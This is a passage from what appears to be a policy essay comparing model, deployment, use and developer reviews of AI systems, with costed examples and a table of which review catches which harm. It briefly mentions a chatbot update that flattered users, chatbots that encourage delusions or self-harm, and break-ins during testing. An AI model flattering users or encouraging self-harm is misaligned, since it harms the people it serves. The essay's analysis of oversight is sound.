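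Whether a model reviewer would see the update depends on when a changed model needs a new approval. An update like this one almost certainly used far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model, so it wouldn't have met the European Commission's test for a new provider. A use reviewer would have had no reason to look either, since people were using ChatGPT for the same things as the week before.

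A deployment permit might have required OpenAI to release each update to a few users first. OpenAI did roughly that, but the results were misleading because people tend to like flattery. A staged release helps only if someone measures the right thing, and in April 2025 a regulator would probably have chosen the same measures as OpenAI.

The developer reviewer would have had the best chance, because the useful warning came from people inside the company. That reviewer could have asked what happens when expert testers dislike a model that scores well, and required a named manager to answer the testers' objections in writing before launch. JPMorgan's model reviewers probably lacked that authority in 2012.

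### One flaw in thousands of products

A flaw in a widely used model can appear in thousands of products from unrelated makers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that earlier research supports a "component sharing hypothesis", that the same people are repeatedly shut out when many organisations adopt the same model.

In the pymetrics records, Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that screened applicants for more than one employer, so a person who failed at one company would automatically fail at the others. More often, employers had different models from the same vendor, and the results were still linked. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than chance would produce. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American employers, and found that the rejections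 looked like independent decisions.

The people who failed everywhere they applied could have passed elsewhere. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants might have had to apply widely to find one of those models. An applicant would need about 25 applications to get the risk of failing everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

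Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that this sort of argument proves less than it seems to. If there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten will be left without one no matter how many algorithms the employers use. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct, because the results depend on one ranking instead of many.

The argument is right about the total number of people without jobs, but it relies on a fixed number of places, and most flaws don't involve one. If a speech model mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", patients using every product built on it can get the wrong dose, and no one else benefits. The point about finding and correcting faults applies to both cases and is a good reason to examine the shared model.

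Separate product reviews are bad at finding rare faults that the products share. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 requests. A reviewer who tries 1,000 requests on one product has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If 10,000 products each get such a review, about 100 reviewers will see the fault once, and most will probably record it as a fluke. A single model reviewer who tries a million requests should see it about ten times.

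Some shared weaknesses don't look like faults. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), which draws on data-science contests, found that programmers who used AI still made different choices themselves, but converged on common defaults when they left a choice to the model. A reviewer who sees one product with a sensible default can't tell that thousands of others have the same one. If an attacker later finds a weakness in that default, every product that uses it is exposed.

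A model review has limits here too, because the tools a product's maker adds can create new faults or abilities. A reviewer of the developer can help by checking that the company collects and compares complaints from different products.

### The cost of reviewing 10,000 products

Suppose 10,000 products use the same model, and 200 of them would cause a serious harm such as unfair screening if nobody reviewed them. Reviewing the model costs $5 million, and reviewing one product for its stated use costs $50,000. These figures are invented, and the chances of success come from the applicant ranker's table.

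| What the regulator does | Total cost | Harms prevented | Cost per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews the model once | $5 million | 2 | About $2 million |
| Reviews all 10,000 products | $500 million | 64 | About $8 million |
| Reviews the 1,000 riskiest products, which include 150 of the 200 | $50 million | 48 | About $1 million |

Reviewing the model costs little but prevents almost none of the harm. Reviewing everything prevents the most harm but costs the most per case. The targeted policy costs less per harm prevented than either, if the regulator can identify the risky products in advance. The regulator can do this fairly well for medicine and hiring, where the subject itself indicates risk.

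The cheapest policy depends on where the harm starts, so the result reverses if all 200 harms come from one flaw in the model. A model review with a 60% chance of finding and removing that flaw would prevent 120 harms on average, at about $42,000 per harm prevented.

New versions of the model complicate the comparison. With four versions a year, the regulator would spend $20 million on model reviews. If every product also needed a new review each time, product reviews would cost $2 billion. No regulator would do that, so in practice the regulator would have to let makers judge whether a new version mattered, as FDA mostly does.

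The limit is often the number of trained reviewers, not money. If 100 people can each review five products a year, clearing the queue would take 20 years. To finish in one year, each would have to review 100 products, spending about two working days on each. If that haste cut detection from 0.8 to 0.1, the use review would prevent 4% of harms instead of 32%, but every product would still carry an approval. Customers might then take less care than they would with no review.

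A long queue also favours established companies, because a start-up with six months of cash can't wait a year for permission.

### Benefits that a review blocks

A review can stop a product that would have done more good than harm. Suppose reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of harmless products. If they review all 10,000 products, they prevent 64 harms and block 490 harmless products, or nearly eight for each harm prevented. That is worthwhile only if a serious harm is at least eight times as bad as losing a useful product. If they review just the 1,000 riskiest, they prevent 48 harms and wrongly block about 43 products.

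Wrongly refusing a model is rarer but has much larger consequences, because it removes all 9,800 harmless products at once. Their makers might move to another model, but that takes time, and the other model might be worse.

The harm from a wrong refusal also depends on what people would use instead. If a regulator blocks hiring software, employers go back to human recruiters. The experiment with fictitious applications found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7% of jobs. That can't be compared directly with the 11% of jobs that failed at pymetrics, because the fictitious applicants had equally good CVs and the real ones may not have. But it shows that a refusal wouldn't restore a fair process.

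Banning AI conversations about health would cause serious losses too, because it would leave people who can't reach or afford a professional without advice. Refusing to approve a model because it can find flaws in software would also deny it to the people who fix them.

Guarding against two of the harms means giving up much less. Users lose little when a reviewer blocks a chatbot's update, because they can keep using the previous version, so the reviewer can be strict even on weak evidence such as a tester's unease. Disconnecting a hacking exercise from the internet also loses nothing if the exercise never needed access.

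### Which review would have caught which harm

These ratings are judgements about how likely each review is to prevent the harm, assuming competent reviewers with enough time. "Good" means the best realistic chance, which is still well short of certain.

| Harm | Model | Deployment | Use | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair screening of job applicants | Poor: unfairness depends on the job and the employer | Fair, or good with a separate test for each job | Good, if the employer declares the use | Poor: sound procedures can include a pooled test |
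| Chatbot that encourages delusions or self-harm | Fair: short tests miss long conversations | Good: testers can try the whole product over time | Poor: the maker never stated the use | Fair: sees complaints, but mostly after release |
| Hackers who hide their purpose | Fair: finds the ability, but can only refuse release | Good on the developer's servers, useless for published weights | Poor: the stated purpose is false | Fair: can speed up the response |
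| Break-ins during testing | Poor: the tests themselves cause the harm | Good, if the test environment counts as a deployment | Poor: the stated use is a sealed simulation | Good, if it covers outside partners |
| Update that changes behaviour | Poor, unless small updates need a new review | Fair: depends on measuring the right thing | Poor: the uses haven't changed | Good: can make managers answer testers' doubts |
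| One flaw in thousands of products | Good for faults in the model itself | Poor: sees one product at a time | Poor: sees one use at a time | Fair: can compare complaints across products |
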